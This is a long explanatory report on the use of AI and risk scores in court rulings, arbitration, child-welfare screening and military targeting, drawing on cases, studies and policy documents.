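These rules assume that judges will check AI output, and some have not. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including quotations that did not exist. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October, the judges said that an intern had used ChatGPT on one ruling and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on the other. Both drafts had gone out before their offices' usual checks.

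An Indian trial court made a similar mistake in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, relying on precedents that AI had fabricated, according to Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts*. These cases show that when a judge delegates drafting to a clerk, the clerk can delegate it again. We can't tell from them how often judges miss such errors, because nobody counts the drafts that judges corrected or the faulty ones that no lawyer challenged.

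The Colombian judgment came from a case in which a judge in Cartagena had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's treatment. He asked ChatGPT questions and included its answers in his ruling. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot. The Wisconsin court accepted a similar argument in *Loomis*, but the Colombian court could see the judge's own reasons set out separately in the ruling.

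### Language models and human judges on the same case

Fabricated citations are an accuracy problem that better models may solve. Even a model that gets the law right, however, might not judge as people do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, a simulated appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The defendant is appealing a conviction in an international war-crimes case. The file has four versions, which vary whether the defendant is sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision is consistent with precedent.

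Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, the reverse of the pattern among the human judges. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

Each of the four versions had only about eight of the 31 judges. A sample that small can reveal a large effect, like that of sympathy, but could easily miss a moderate effect of precedent, so the result doesn't show that federal judges ignore precedent.

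Posner and Saran reported a second comparison in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), based on an earlier experiment in which 61 federal judges had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5, OpenAI's model from August 2025, gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges gave it about 52% of the time. Some versions of the case used a flexible standard instead of a fixed rule, so some of the judges' departures may have been legitimate discretion. Even so, the perfect score is hard to dismiss, and stronger models have come out since.

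There are good reasons to want a judge who follows the rules this strictly. People can plan around rules only if courts apply them predictably, and two litigants with the same legal claim should get the same result even if one is more likeable. Legislators also have more right than any single judge to decide what the law should be. A judge moved by sympathy may be responding to a defendant's looks, accent or race without knowing it.

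The people who write a rule can't foresee every case. When a rule produces a result that seems plainly unfair, a judge may read it more narrowly, which is one way the law improves. Sympathy for a defendant can be the first sign that a precedent is wrong. According to a University of Chicago Law School summary of a *Washington Post* column, judges' departures from the law may reveal their fallibility or their superior wisdom, and these may be the same thing.

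The experiments can't settle this, because they measure agreement with the law and not whether the outcome was just. The same problem arose with Virginia's lenient sentences for young offenders. Other experiments suggest that language models have trouble following the law and doing justice at the same time. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Their answers also varied much less than people's. Consistency is usually good, but a model used by every court would repeat its mistakes in all of them. Different judges make different mistakes, which partly offset one another and give appeal courts conflicting rulings to compare.

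Posner himself does not expect the machines to take over soon. In a lecture in April 2026, he argued that they are unlikely to replace human judges in the near future, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

AI has come closest to deciding real disputes in arbitration. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit that administers private arbitrations, opened its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes. According to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page, the service now also covers commercial disputes. It still takes only two-party cases that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and both parties must opt in.

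In the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI arbitrator system, the parties upload their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarizes them, and the parties correct the summaries. A human arbitrator reviews the summaries and the parties' comments, and then the AI analyses the key issues and drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before issuing it in their own name. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

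The AAA's AI frames the issues, analyses them and proposes the outcome, so the arbitrator starts with a recommendation, as a Doctronic reviewer does. The AAA nevertheless describes the result as "100% Human Judgment". Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* noted that the AAA had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions or the draft. It also gave the fee for a claim as $2,500, which covers administration and the arbitrator's pay. If an arbitrator charged $500 an hour, the entire fee would buy five hours. That could be enough for a simple dispute over an unpaid invoice, but not for one with a thick file of engineering reports.

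The parties can't judge the quality of the arbitrator's review because they never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. The AAA could help by publishing how often arbitrators change the outcome the AI proposes.

The AI arbitrator's provider claims that it cuts costs by 35–45% and resolves disputes 20–25% faster. The National Law Review attributes the same figures to early testing. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had not issued its first award as of March 2026, so the savings are at least partly a forecast. The slow start suggests that offering an AI arbitrator is easier than getting both sides of a dispute to accept one.

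In March 2026 the AAA added a Resolution Simulator, which gives a party a non-binding assessment of a dispute before anyone files a claim. Rules that require a human decision do not apply to these assessments. If companies came to trust them, many might settle at the predicted figure, and the AI would in effect resolve those disputes without formally deciding them.

A Canadian competitor, ADR Chambers (2026), describes the AI's role more bluntly. Its aiADR service, launched in August 2026 for small claims, offers a fixed fee and a result in under two months. The AI makes the findings and "reaches a decision". A human arbitrator only checks that decision, confirming that the reasoning is sound before the company releases the award.

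### The award that a Quebec court annulled

In April 2026 the Superior Court of Québec set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied on AI. An association representing accommodation providers had claimed about C$1.2 million in back payments from Santé Québec, the public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the association had missed a 90-day deadline in the contract. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, cases and scholarship that did not exist were central to his reasoning. The court said he had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, 2026). The case did not involve the AAA's system or aiADR.

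The association had also argued that the 90-day deadline was illegal. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the court rejected this argument because an arbitrator's error of law is not a reason to annul an award, and it considered the deadline valid in any event. The court annulled the award even though it agreed with the arbitrator on the main legal point. In Quebec, an arbitrator who lets a machine do his reasoning can have his award annulled even if he reaches the right answer, so the requirement that a human decide does not depend on accuracy.

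The court did not ban AI, and it might have upheld the award if the arbitrator had verified the sources or if the false ones had been minor. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) adds that the court's guidelines also apply to judges' own decisions.

The fake citations exposed the arbitrator's reliance on AI. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance without such glaring errors. As models invent fewer sources, an arbitrator could delegate just as much and leave no trace. The rule would still apply, but the losing party would find it much harder to prove a breach.

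### Whether consent is enough

The Quebec court reasoned that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision from that person. Parties who knowingly choose an AI don't expect a person to decide, so this reasoning would not apply to them. But the court also relied on public confidence in justice, which the parties can't waive on everyone else's behalf.

National laws may also prevent AI from serving as an arbitrator. In French domestic arbitration, only a natural person may serve. Under the New York Convention, the treaty by which most countries enforce foreign awards, a court may refuse to enforce an award if the procedure departed from the parties' agreement. An award made by AI alone would pass that test if both parties had agreed to the procedure. A court may also refuse to enforce an award that violates its country's public policy, and it is much less certain that an AI-only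 award would pass that test.

Uncertainty about whether courts will enforce AI-only awards gives arbitration companies a reason to keep a person involved even where no law clearly requires one. The losing party will look for grounds to avoid paying, and an award that may be unenforceable is worth little to the winner. Having a person sign the award reduces that risk at little expense. If a few important courts enforced AI-only awards, companies would quickly have less commercial reason to require the signature.

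Consent also has limits. Two builders who agree to an AI arbitrator after a dispute has begun are making a real choice, but a customer who accepts one in a company's standard terms may not know the clause is there. And people can only give up rights that are theirs, so a defendant can't agree to let a private program try him for a crime. But when informed parties are disputing money and both have said they don't want a human signature, it is hard to see what requiring one protects. They could get much the same result by signing a contract to pay whatever amount the program sets.

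### Whether backlog has the same effect

Litigants in a state court don't choose its procedure, but a long enough backlog might still push the court toward automation. India has more than 56 million pending cases, according to rawveg, and people can wait decades for a hearing. For some litigants, the alternative to an AI judge is therefore no decision while it still matters to them. ADR Chambers makes a similar argument for its small claims, which often cost more to arbitrate than they are worth.

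Indian courts have so far responded to their case backlog by automating supporting tasks rather than decisions. Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025) describes software that transcribes hearings and records witnesses' testimony, and judges who are testing AI for research and translation. Chief Justice Surya Kant wants automation to go no further, saying of these tools, "we do not want this to overpower our judicial decision-making", as reported in Outlook India's *Supreme Court's Jurisdiction On AI*.

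If a judge must do part of the work on every case herself, that limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a case takes her ten hours and software can do six of them. She can then decide two and a half times as many cases, but better software won't raise that number as long as she spends four hours on each. An arbitration company that reaches this limit can hire more arbitrators and charge for them. A court needs public money to hire more judges, and without it, the easiest way to shorten the queue is for each judge to spend less time on the drafts she signs.

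## Child welfare screening and removal

A judge makes the final decision on whether parents permanently lose a child. Before that, social workers make several decisions about the family that no court reviews. Agencies have introduced risk scores mainly for the earliest of these decisions, made when someone calls a hotline to report that a child may be in danger.

### From the hotline to the court

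*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes how a large Colorado county handles reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. About three-quarters of reports come from people legally required to make them, such as teachers, police officers and doctors. A hotline worker writes down the allegations. The next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers, led by a supervisor, reads them alongside the family's history and decides whether to send an investigator, a step called screening. The team sends one in about 30% of cases, compared with a national average of about 50%. If the team closes a report, the family often never learns that they were reported.

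The investigator visits the home, decides whether the evidence supports the allegations, and may recommend help for the family or, in extreme cases, foster care. A judge must approve taking a child away against the parents' wishes. In an emergency, the police or, in some states, a caseworker can remove the child first, but a court must review the removal within days.

Only a judge can permanently end parents' legal rights. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must support such a request with at least clear and convincing evidence. New York had required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning a claim is more likely true than not. The Court reasoned that a standard of proof divides the risk of a mistake between the two sides, and that an equal division was unfair to parents, who had much more to lose.

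No risk score could meet that standard, because the court needs proof of what the parents have done. The score in the Colorado county predicted whether the agency would remove the child within two years, and even the highest score meant only a 48% chance of removal.

Hotline workers screen allegations without a judge or a standard of proof. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, and rules one out when the allegation would not count as abuse or neglect even if it were true. Workers have discretion over the remaining cases, so a score can have the most influence on those. An investigation is much less serious than a removal, but it can be intrusive and traumatic, and about 37% of American children go through one before adulthood.

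### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its hotline workers a risk score. The workers could already look up hundreds of facts about each family but found it hard to use so much information systematically. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool worked in its first seventeen months.

The tool uses records about everyone named in a report, including their age, earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal cases and behavioural health. One model estimates the chance that the agency will place the child outside the home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The developers trained both on reports from April 2010 to July 2014. The software converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of cases.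 It shows the worker the highest score that either model gives any child in the family.

If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the report is labelled a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the worker can still close it if a supervisor approves. The county made investigation the default for these families but kept the final decision with people.

The county also did some of what Green asks of governments. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), researchers carried out an ethical analysis before the launch, and others independently evaluated the tool's impact afterwards.

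A more basic problem is that both models predict what callers and officials will do, which is only a rough guide to whether a child is in danger. If neighbours and teachers report poor families more readily, the models will rate poor families as higher risk. The public records also contain more information about families who rely on public services than about those who can pay for a private therapist.

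### Whether workers noticed wrong scores

After the launch, the county discovered that the software had been miscalculating some inputs, often by returning zero where a family did have a record. Most of the displayed scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. Deliberately misleading workers about children who may be in danger would be unethical, so the fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare opportunity to study how workers respond to wrong scores. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. The analysis covered 11,802 reports, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

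After the launch, workers still investigated about 45% of reports, but they used the tool to choose which ones. Among reports whose correct score would earn the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. When the label appeared on the screen, they investigated 66% of reports and closed the rest, even though each closure needed a supervisor's approval.

When the tool flagged a family by mistake, they still investigated 57% of the time. The drop suggests that they noticed something was wrong in some cases. The study can't show how many of the wrongly flagged families they would have investigated without the label.

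The workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers' suspicions were usually reasonable. When a score was too high, the workers mostly treated it as correct, except in the highest range.

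These workers did better than the doctors an AI had misled, probably because they had other evidence. They knew what the caller had said and could open the family's records, which still showed the correct history. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have never screened a call without a score, would catch as many errors.

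### Race and the workers' discretion

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) compared four years of workers' screening decisions in Allegheny with those the score alone would have produced. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9% under the workers' decisions and would have been 20% under the score alone. In interviews, workers said they weighed the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations.

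County officials correctly called this comparison hypothetical, since the tool never decides alone, but only a hypothetical comparison can estimate what would happen if it did. The county also sent the researchers an updated dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) repeated the calculations with that data, and the main result held.

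A smaller gap isn't necessarily better for children. If Black children score higher because people report their families more readily, the workers were correcting an unfair pattern. But if some score higher because they are in more danger, closing the gap may have left those children without help. The share of children investigated doesn't show which explanation is right.

The result also doesn't show that introducing the tool made racial disparities worse, because it compares workers' decisions with those of the tool alone, not with their own decisions before the launch. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the launch and found that workers investigated slightly fewer Black children and slightly more white children afterward.

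### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills measured whether children were safer, which neither Allegheny study did. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. It randomly assigned each family to have its score shown to the screening team or hidden, and the family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. As in Allegheny, the score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the risk of removal within two years, but this county set no threshold and let teams depart from the score without a supervisor's approval. When teams could see the score, they wrote it in their notes at least 73% of the time.

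The researchers then used statewide hospital records to build an index of harm from six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as those for injuries and exposure to drugs. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had the score, about a ninth of the difference between children the agency later placed in foster care and other children. Admissions involving an injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children.

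The evidence for these effects is encouraging but not strong. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 5 times in 100 for the index and about 7 times in 100 for injuries. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no clear effect on removals, though the trial was too small to detect a moderate one.

Surprisingly, the score helped teams choose better among the families who didn't score high. Teams with the score investigated no more families overall than teams without it, and they investigated high-scoring families no more often. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6% without the score, and the children whom the teams left alone had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards. Meeting notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often. Nearly all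 of the benefit came from complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers with the score spent less effort piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to what the caller had just reported.

As with judges, how often workers follow a score is therefore a poor measure of its value. The Colorado teams may have benefited from a score they hardly followed.

The trial gives weaker evidence about race. When teams couldn't see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and when they could, the gap nearly disappeared. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23.

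Grimon and Mills could not test the score alone because letting it decide was legally and practically impossible. They simulated this instead and concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the score would have done by itself. One reason is that the software did not have the new allegation and relied mostly on the family's history. A language model that could read the hotline worker's notes would remove much of the workers' advantage, so the result may not hold for newer systems.

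### The death in Mie

In Japan, the local child guidance centre decides whether to take a child into temporary custody, which in principle lasts up to two months. Mie prefecture began using an AI system across its centres in 2020. The system compares a new case with the centres' past cases and displays the share of similar ones in which staff took the child into custody. If staff had been too cautious about removing children in those cases, the share would reflect that caution.

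In May 2023 a four-year-old girl died in the city of Tsu, and police later arrested her mother. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Mie Prefecture had decided against custody "based on an artificial intelligence assessment", and other coverage stressed that the AI had given a figure of only 39%. The prefecture's inquiry examined how each agency had handled the case and reached a very different conclusion (Mie Prefecture, *三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会報告書*, 2024).

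In February 2022 the girl's nursery told the centre that she had bruises on both cheeks and both ears and had said her mother hurt her. Staff spoke to the mother at her front door, advised her on raising the child and decided not to take the girl into custody. The inquiry found that they had hardly used the AI in making this decision. Its results were usually not available until the next day, and login records showed no sign that the caseworker or her managers had looked at any on the day of the decision. *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025) reports that the 39% figure appeared a day after the decision and more than a year before the girl died.

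The figure would probably not have helped much anyway, because the system works from a risk sheet on which staff had ticked "no" for things they had not checked. A simpler set of rules would have been more useful. The Mie Prefectural Child Guidance Center's *三重県におけるAIを活用した児童虐待支援システムの導入について*, a slide presentation on the system, lists circumstances in which staff should consider custody, including a bruise above the neck and loss of contact with the parent or child.

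Both applied to this girl. She stopped attending nursery in July 2022, and the nursery asked the centre to visit her in August and again in December, but nobody went. In May 2023 the centre realised it had not seen her for about ten months, and she collapsed eight days later. According to the inquiry, a visit in December might have revealed neglect.

Kishimoto and Kudo call the AI a scapegoat, because the coverage drew attention away from the people who made the decision. This is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because the AI was blamed for human failures. The inquiry even recommended making better use of AI, and the prefecture responded by telling staff to check the AI's risk ratings consistently.

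### Japan's national tool

The Japanese government spent about a billion yen on a separate tool to help with custody decisions at centres throughout the country. The developers trained it on about 5,000 records. Staff would answer 91 yes-or-no questions, and the software would rate the need for custody from 0 to 100.

In 2024, centres run by ten local governments tried the tool on 100 past cases. Senior staff doubted the score in 62 of them. They considered 41 scores too low and 13 too high, and in the other eight the range was too wide to use. In December 2024, the Children and Families Agency, which was responsible for the tool, decided to postpone its release because a wrong score might lead to a wrong decision about a child's life. Newspapers reported the decision in March 2025.

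*Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025) reports that the tool was wrong in about 60% of cases. But the trial treated the managers' opinions as the correct answers, so a tool that judged better than they did would also have seemed to fail. The managers still had good reasons to doubt the tool, because its yes-or-no questions recorded that a child had an injury but not how bad it was, and left out weight loss. In Mie, the inquiry named the girl's failure to gain weight over about a year as a sign of neglect that everyone had missed.

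Japan has given judges a larger role in removals. Since June 2025, a child guidance centre that takes a child into custody without the parents' consent has had to ask a judge for a warrant no later than seven days after custody begins.

### Withdrawals and scrutiny in the United States

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey that found 26 states had considered using predictive tools in child welfare. Some agencies had already stopped using them. In 2017, Illinois ended a program that scored children from 1 to 100. The Associated Press (2017), citing a newspaper's findings, reported that the program had data-entry errors and failed to link cases about siblings.

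Oregon built its own screening tool, modeled partly on Allegheny's. According to *Child-Welfare Agency Drops AI*, a newsletter article, the tool drew on more than 180 facts about each report, and social workers made the decision. In 2022, weeks after the Associated Press published an investigation of racial disparities in Allegheny, Oregon announced that it would stop using the tool, and workers switched to a structured questionnaire. The requirement that a person make the decision had not reassured the tool's critics.

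Allegheny kept its tool. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups. The department does not appear to have announced any findings. The concern about disability is understandable, because behavioural-health records can show that a parent has sought treatment for a disability. The Colorado county left disability out of its model.

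In an undated webinar transcript from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, a designer of the Allegheny and Colorado tools says her team is expanding a risk model across Los Angeles County. In November 2025 the US president ordered the health department to promote predictive analytics and AI in child welfare, for tasks such as recruiting foster carers and matching them with children.

### Language models and the case record

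Japan's child welfare agency now plans to use software for paperwork, transcribing and summarising interviews and phone calls. It wants any future risk tool to learn from written notes instead of ticked boxes. Child guidance centres handled almost 215,000 reports of abuse in the 2022 financial year, so less typing could give staff more time to visit children.

Software that writes a caseworker's notes could also affect later decisions without recommending one, because supervisors and judges rely on those notes. In 2024, the information commissioner of Victoria, Australia, reported that a child protection worker had apparently used ChatGPT to draft a court report. The father had allegedly used a doll for sexual purposes, but the report presented the doll as evidence that the parents provided suitable toys. The commissioner found that the error had not changed the outcome, but ordered the department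 to block such tools until November 2026.

A person had signed that report, and a judge was going to decide the case. Neither safeguard helps much if the caseworker doesn't check the draft, because the judge can't know what it leaves out. Better models will make fewer crude mistakes of this kind, but a fluent summary can still drop a detail that matters, such as a child's remark about her mother, and only someone who was there would notice. Guha, a researcher at the University of Toronto, reports in undated slides on Canadian case notes that language models struggled to identify the goals of a family's service plan. Newer models may do better.

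### Why caseworkers get blamed either way

Caseworkers can face severe punishment for missing abuse. In 2023 an Illinois court convicted a former child-protection worker of child endangerment over his handling of a report about a bruised boy. The boy's mother killed him four months after the report. A risk score increases a caseworker's risk of punishment because it leaves a record that an inquiry can later use against them.

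| Score | What the worker does | If she is wrong | What others can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Closes the report | A child is hurt | She ignored a warning |
| High | Investigates | An innocent family goes through an investigation | Little, since the score supports her |
| Low | Closes the report | A child is hurt | She trusted a computer over the caller |
| Low | Investigates | An innocent family goes through an investigation | She wasted scarce time |

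A screener who follows a low risk score is less protected than she seems, because she also heard the allegation and people will ask why she didn't act on it. Investigating is usually safer for her whatever the score, although the family may suffer for it. If screeners respond to this pressure, they would be expected to override low scores more readily than high ones.

The Allegheny figures fit this prediction. Workers investigated around 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, and they corrected scores that were too low much more often than scores that were too high. But there are other explanations. For example, the software fault mostly erased parts of a family's history, which workers could still see if they opened the file. No study has isolated the effect of blame on overrides. Workers also still closed a third of the flagged reports.

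Limited staff also prevent workers from investigating every report. The share of reports investigated stayed almost the same in both Allegheny and Colorado after workers began using the tools, so each defensive investigation probably replaced another.

An agency can change these incentives through the rules it attaches to a score. In Allegheny, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report. This made overriding the score more trouble, but it also meant the worker didn't bear the blame alone. In Colorado, teams had to decide unanimously, and nobody faced consequences for ignoring the score. Investigations shifted toward high-scoring families in Allegheny but not in Colorado. The counties differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

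The Colorado county also did not show investigators the score, so they formed their own view of the family. Mie's presentation tells staff to accept that some children they take into custody will prove not to have needed it. This protects workers who act too soon, but not those who decide with good reason to leave a child at home.

More accurate scores would probably make overrides harder to defend, just as a more accurate AI would make it harder for a radiologist to defend rejecting its findings. A worker might then stop overriding high scores even when she had relevant information that the software lacked, though the agency could still say that a person made every decision.

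## Military targeting

No court reviews a military strike before it happens. The law of war relies instead on the people who plan and order the strike, but it doesn't state that a person must choose each target. American policy doesn't require this either, although the Pentagon claims that a human is always in the loop.

### What the law asks of a commander

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts its basic rules on targeting as customary law.

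*Distinction* means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Under *precautions*, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check what the target is, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

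Better software could help most with distinction, because much of it is recognising things. But whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep can depend more on what he is doing than on how he looks. Proportionality is harder to delegate to software. A program could estimate how many people are in a building, but someone still has to decide how many deaths would be too many for the advantage gained, and that decision, like deciding what an offender deserves, isn't a prediction.

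A court can convict a commander of a war crime for ordering an unlawful attack, or for failing to stop subordinates' crimes that he knew or should have known about. Punishment for an honest mistake is much milder. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, because its investigation found that they had not known the building was a hospital. A commander who trusted a machine's wrong identification could probably offer a similar defence, which would leave something close to the responsibility gap that Sparrow fears.

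The protocol places these duties on people but does not mention machines. It therefore works mainly as a rule about who is accountable for the result, much like the rule that company officers must certify regulatory filings. On one reading, a commander could release a weapon that picks its own targets and still obey the law if he had good reason to expect it to hit only lawful ones.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

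The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone switches it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, used the phrase "human operator", but the meaning is the same because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

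The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Type of weapon | What the operator does | Do senior officials review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or a specific group of targets | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can stop an attack | Yes, unless it only defends bases, crews or uncrewed vehicles against objects such as missiles |
| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

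A human operator chooses the target of a semi-autonomous weapon, but software may find possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones she selects and decide when to fire. The directive therefore allows software to take over a good deal of the operator's work without any senior review.

The operator may also select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation it spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose.

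The directive's central requirement for all these weapons is a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The glossary doesn't define the phrase. According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

The directive requires the weapon's design to make human judgment possible, but does not specify when anyone must use that judgment. A commander could use it when deciding to launch an autonomous weapon and setting the area and time in which it may attack, without ever seeing the targets. The directive does require the weapon to stay within the limits the commander intended, and to break off the attack or request more input from the operator if it can't.

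Autonomous weapons that need senior review go through it twice. The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. Before troops can use it, the policy chief and the vice chairman review it again, this time with the acquisition chief. They check, among other things, that it works against an enemy trying to defeat it, that operators can understand its controls and switch it off, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A big enough change to the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets requires a new review, so the old approval does not automatically cover a better model.

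The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders also can't tell how strict the review is, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the 2012 version did not require a human in the loop and never used the phrase. The 2023 version doesn't use it either. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of such weapons.

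The directive also does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software that reads intelligence and recommends whom to strike probably falls outside it, as long as a person or another system fires. This is a large gap, because language models are most useful for this kind of work.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, whose AI model Claude the military was already using on its classified networks. According to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

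Anthropic was asking for a stricter rule than the Pentagon's directive, which allows a weapon to make that decision once senior officials have approved the weapon. Better models could resolve the company's concern about reliability, but its demand for a human decision would still apply if it rests on who ought to decide, and not only on who decides better.

The dispute did not stop the military from using Claude to help find targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* repeats reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. But it suggests a good deal of partial substitution, which a rule about the final decision barely limits.

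Early in the war, an American strike hit a girls' school next to a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. The military had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. Neither Bloomberg nor NOTUS reports that AI chose the target. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might prevent such mistakes, for example by comparing each target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to check. This would use software to catch human errors while leaving the decision to a person.

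### The doctrine approved in April

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures American forces use to decide what to strike. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported on it in June.

A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It predicts a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person "on the loop". According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

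The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but does not provide any.

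When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". This may accurately describe current practice in attacks. Just Security interprets the directive as meaning that the military does not now authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and says it is aware of no report that the military has used one. But the official's statement does not specify which decisions count as critical, and the doctrine concerns future practice.

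Another official told NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 states that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such statement, and it includes a category for weapons that attack while the operator only watches. Legislators and voters who believe the official's claim may see no need for a new law.

If people are to monitor machines instead of directing them, the monitoring has to be good. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the results. Six of the ten officials surveyed had identified risks in using their project in the field. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, though a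 2021 Pentagon memo encourages such monitoring. The office that helps teach staff the responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and monitoring here means checking how well the technology works over time, not watching each attack. Still, a military that isn't sure it will do those checks has given little evidence that it is ready to depend on watching each attack.

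### The June memorandum and the missing directive

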